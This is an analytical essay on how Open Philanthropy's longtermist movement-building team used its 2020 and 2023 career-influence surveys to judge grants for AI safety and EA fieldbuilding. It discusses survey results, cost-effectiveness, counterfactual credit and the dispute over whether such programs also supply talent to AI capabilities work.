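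## How the results have been used to judge programs

Rose published the results in 2021 without announcing any change to Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, and called the survey one of many types of evidence the team considered. In March 2022, Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the team now spent less time evaluating grants and more time creating new programs through which people could apply for money.

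### Less evaluation, more new programs

Zabel gave three reasons for the change. The team knew its regular grantees better by then, and a funder learns less from its fifth evaluation of an organization than from its first. Much more money had become available for longtermist work. The team's own research also suggested that its past grants were mostly recruiting promising people at reasonable rates.

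Zabel did not name this research, some of which was unpublished, but the description closely fits the 2020 survey. Most of the people studied did work that the team's advisors considered promising, and enough of them credited projects the team was funding, even without being prompted with a list, to fit the description. The phrase "at reasonable rates" is harder to trace to the survey, because Rose's published scores don't account for what each program cost. That part of the judgment may rest on the unpublished work.

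The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By March 2022, it had committed more than $65 million for that year, partly because of a few unusually large grants.

Zabel reasoned that if nearly every familiar kind of grant will clear the bar for funding, studying each grant more closely will rarely change the decision. Grantmakers can do more good by creating new opportunities, such as undergraduate scholarships and grants for developing university courses. This makes sense as long as there is enough money for everything above the bar. But Zabel also thought that, even among grants above the bar, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If money runs short, a funder needs to know which grants do the most good, and careful evaluation becomes worthwhile again.

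The team also began to care more about saving people's time than saving money. In a reply to a comment, Zabel compared two ways of changing someone's career. Advice from 80,000 Hours takes a moderate amount of money and a lot of advisors' time, while a scholarship takes much more money but no advisor's time. Zabel thought the scholarship could still be the better choice, because committed longtermists' time was scarcer than money.

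Zabel also expected the team to do more with high-school students, and linked to a list of reasons. The list was probably Buck's September 2020 essay on high-school outreach, since the Forum lists Zabel's update among the posts that link to it. That essay came out before the survey could have produced any results. But in the comments, Zabel credited the team's research with increasing the focus on high schoolers and leading some organizations to raise salaries. The survey seems to have strengthened a case that Zabel had already helped to make.

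It is unclear what 80,000 Hours and CFAR learned from using the questionnaire to evaluate themselves. In the public summary of its *Annual Review*, 80,000 Hours (2020) said it had become more confident that it was useful to the most promising new longtermists but had otherwise hardly changed its view of its cost-effectiveness. The summary does not mention the survey, so the survey answers may not be the reason. CFAR does not seem to have published what it learned.

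### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal, who joined Zabel's team in 2021, published some results of the repeat survey in early 2026. Bergal says the survey reached a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers.

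One question asked for the four most important influences on the respondent's career, without offering a list. Answers could be as personal as "my partner". Bergal sorted them by hand and found that 60% of respondents had named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. These were some of the answers:

| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
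| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The top programs in the later survey were also prominent in the 2020 results. Bergal warned that the later sample might be unrepresentative, since the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have primed them to think of things Open Philanthropy funded. Bergal wrote that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

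The results mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal advised against treating them as current. For example, MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, was still new in 2023, and only six respondents listed it. Bergal named it in 2026 as one of the team's biggest grantees, but the survey provides very little evidence about it.

The 60% figure also depends on how many programs the team funds. A small grant to every group and conference in the field the day before the survey would have raised the figure without changing anything in the respondents' pasts. The figure shows that people often enter the field through programs the team supports, but it doesn't measure how much the team's money added to those programs.

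Others have used the figure to promote fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites it under the heading "Fieldbuilding works". 80,000 Hours is one of the team's grantees and was the second most common answer in the survey.

### The 2026 case for capacity building

Bergal used the survey in a broader argument for choosing capacity building as a career. A person could spend a little time on direct work, such as safety research, or on persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for life. Persuading the friend would nearly double what the person achieves over their lifetime. The argument holds only if such persuasion can work and the direct work given up is not too valuable.

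Bergal took the survey answers as evidence that deliberate efforts often influence people's careers, though one might expect careers to depend too much on chance for anyone to influence them reliably. Bergal concluded that many of the people whom larger AI safety organizations are only just hiring would do more good by founding or helping to start capacity-building organizations. The larger organizations included Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

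The surveys provide much less evidence about the second requirement, and Bergal acknowledged having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Direct work also brings people in, a lesson Zabel had drawn from the team's earlier research. Good research can recruit as effectively as programs designed for recruiting, because it creates jobs and shows that progress is possible. FHI and OpenAI, both research organizations, were among the top scorers in 2020. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with Bergal that people undervalue capacity building, but wanted those doing direct work to do more of it themselves. On that view, moving a good researcher into a full-time recruiting job could remove some of the work that attracts recruits.

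A commenter on Bergal's post objected that new recruits might not have enough time to become useful. The commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who started on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. One reply was that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, which depends less on research skill. Another was that some university students had started doing useful work within a year of getting involved.

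Rose estimated a longer delay, two to four years before an advisor noticed someone. Both estimates can be right, since people may do useful work before anyone well connected hears of it, and the one-year figure describes only the faster cases. But if the typical delay is closer to Rose's estimate, the objection is strong in the case of programs aimed at beginners.

### Cost, the next grant and what would have happened anyway

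Even if every respondent remembered perfectly, a high score would not be enough to justify a grant. Suppose two programs each receive 300 impact points. The first runs workshops on a budget of $3 million, and the second supports student groups on $600,000. They tie in the ranking, but the student groups get 500 points per million dollars and the workshops only 100.

Suppose the funder has another $600,000 to give. The most promising universities all have student groups already, and new groups elsewhere would add only 30 points. The workshops have been turning away strong applicants for lack of space and could use the money to add 90 points. The next grant should go to the workshops, even though their past results per dollar are five times worse.

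80,000 Hours thought it had changed fewer careers in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. Its leading explanation was that it had reached a new audience between 2015 and 2017 and quickly found the people who were easiest to help. Open Philanthropy's first survey covers this unusually good period, so a funder who used it to predict the effect of a larger grant in 2021 could easily have expected too much.

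A funder also needs to know what would have happened without the program. Bergal collected career stories from people in the field and acknowledged that they were cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient Giving, knew people at Oxford who cared about AI safety and guessed that, without them, starting to take the subject seriously would have taken perhaps six months longer. Julian Hazell, also at Coefficient Giving, would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but credited a grant and a fellowship with speeding this up a lot.

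Any of these influences could appear among someone's top four, but their effects differ greatly in size. A program that leads someone to start a 30-year career six months sooner adds a sixtieth to its length. Those months may be worth more if the next few years matter most for AI, or if an early start leads to opportunities that would not have come later. The survey's scores do not distinguish between careers that a program made possible and careers that would have started later without it.

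Neel Nanda's story shows how hard it can be to divide the credit. Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's novel at 14, attended the ESPR summer program at 17 or 18, and joined the EA group at Cambridge. A call with 80,000 Hours made a career in AI safety seem more realistic. Nanda still nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of AI safety internships.

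If losing any one of the first four influences would have sent Nanda into finance, a funder could credit each of them with the whole career and, by adding up the credits, count four careers instead of one. If any one of the four would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, even though removing all four would have changed the outcome. The programs' individual effects can therefore add up to far more or far less than the field gained.

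80,000 Hours tried to allow for this in estimating the effect of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for about 100 careers, an impressive result for a team of seven. But this estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 points. If the courses raised the likelihood by only one percentage point, the total would be about 10 careers. Asking graduates whether the course helped would not settle which figure is closer. Comparing applicants BlueDot narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would be more informative, if enough of both could be followed for a few years.

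### The funder as judge

Open Philanthropy's own opinion of people also affected how its grants were judged. Zabel wrote that grants were recruiting promising people, and the team and its advisors decided who counted as promising. Funding could reinforce this pattern, because a large grant helps a program introduce its participants to well-connected people, who may then recommend those participants for the next survey.

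Using the survey to judge the grants is not completely circular, because the answers could have counted against them. Respondents were free to credit their families, a teacher or their own curiosity, and in 2023 two fifths of them named nothing that the team was funding. If hardly anyone had mentioned a grantee, the team would have had a strong reason to reconsider the grants. The unprompted answers are therefore the most useful part of the evidence, and Zabel was right to emphasize them.

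The 2020 EA Survey was open, so Open Philanthropy did not select its respondents, but the leading influences were similar. Rethink Priorities reports that 38.7% of respondents chose personal contacts, 37.1% the 80,000 Hours website, 32.1% GiveWell and 25.6% EA groups. All of these except GiveWell also did well in Open Philanthropy's first survey, so their results there are probably not just a product of whom it invited. GiveWell's weaker result there shows that the choice of respondents still matters a great deal.

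The open survey also asked about negative influences on people's involvement in EA. Personal contacts again came first, at 13.2%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 9.6%. Rethink Priorities thought this was likely because more people had come across them. That probably also explains some of their lead among positive influences. Agreement between two surveys on which programs have helped the most people doesn't show which programs help the largest share of those they reach, or which would do the most with another grant.

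### Disagreement about the value of the careers

Using the surveys to judge programs assumes that bringing people into the field does good. Bergal acknowledged that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make matters worse. Bergal's best guess was that the benefits had been much larger than the harm, even after counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor convicted of fraud after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. The surveys can do little to confirm this overall judgment about the movement's history because they mostly reached people who had stayed.

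Several commenters worried that safety programs also supply talent to companies building more powerful AI. One person replied that this need not be a serious problem, using invented numbers to illustrate. If 10,000 people are advancing AI's capabilities and 1,000 are working on safety, a program that adds 500 to each group lowers the ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers from 10:1 to 7:1. But whether the program does more good than harm depends on how much the 500 additional capabilities workers speed up progress, which the ratio doesn't measure.

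The actual split between safety and capabilities work for MATS is much better than the 50–50 in the example. One commenter cited an alumni analysis in which 78% were working on safety and 1.4% on capabilities, though the 78% included 29% who were doing independent research. Another, writing on behalf of the program, cited more recent data with a less favorable ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 capabilities job.

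One commenter made the broader objection that efforts to draw attention to AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that capacity building may therefore have done more harm than good so far. Others replied that anyone who blames capacity building for those companies must also credit it with the whole movement concerned with AI risk, without which the world would be facing the same technology less prepared.

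This dispute affects how to read the 2020 scores. Someone who thought OpenAI was making the world more dangerous would give many of its employees low or even negative weights, where the judges gave them high ones. The same survey answers would then count against the programs that led people to OpenAI.
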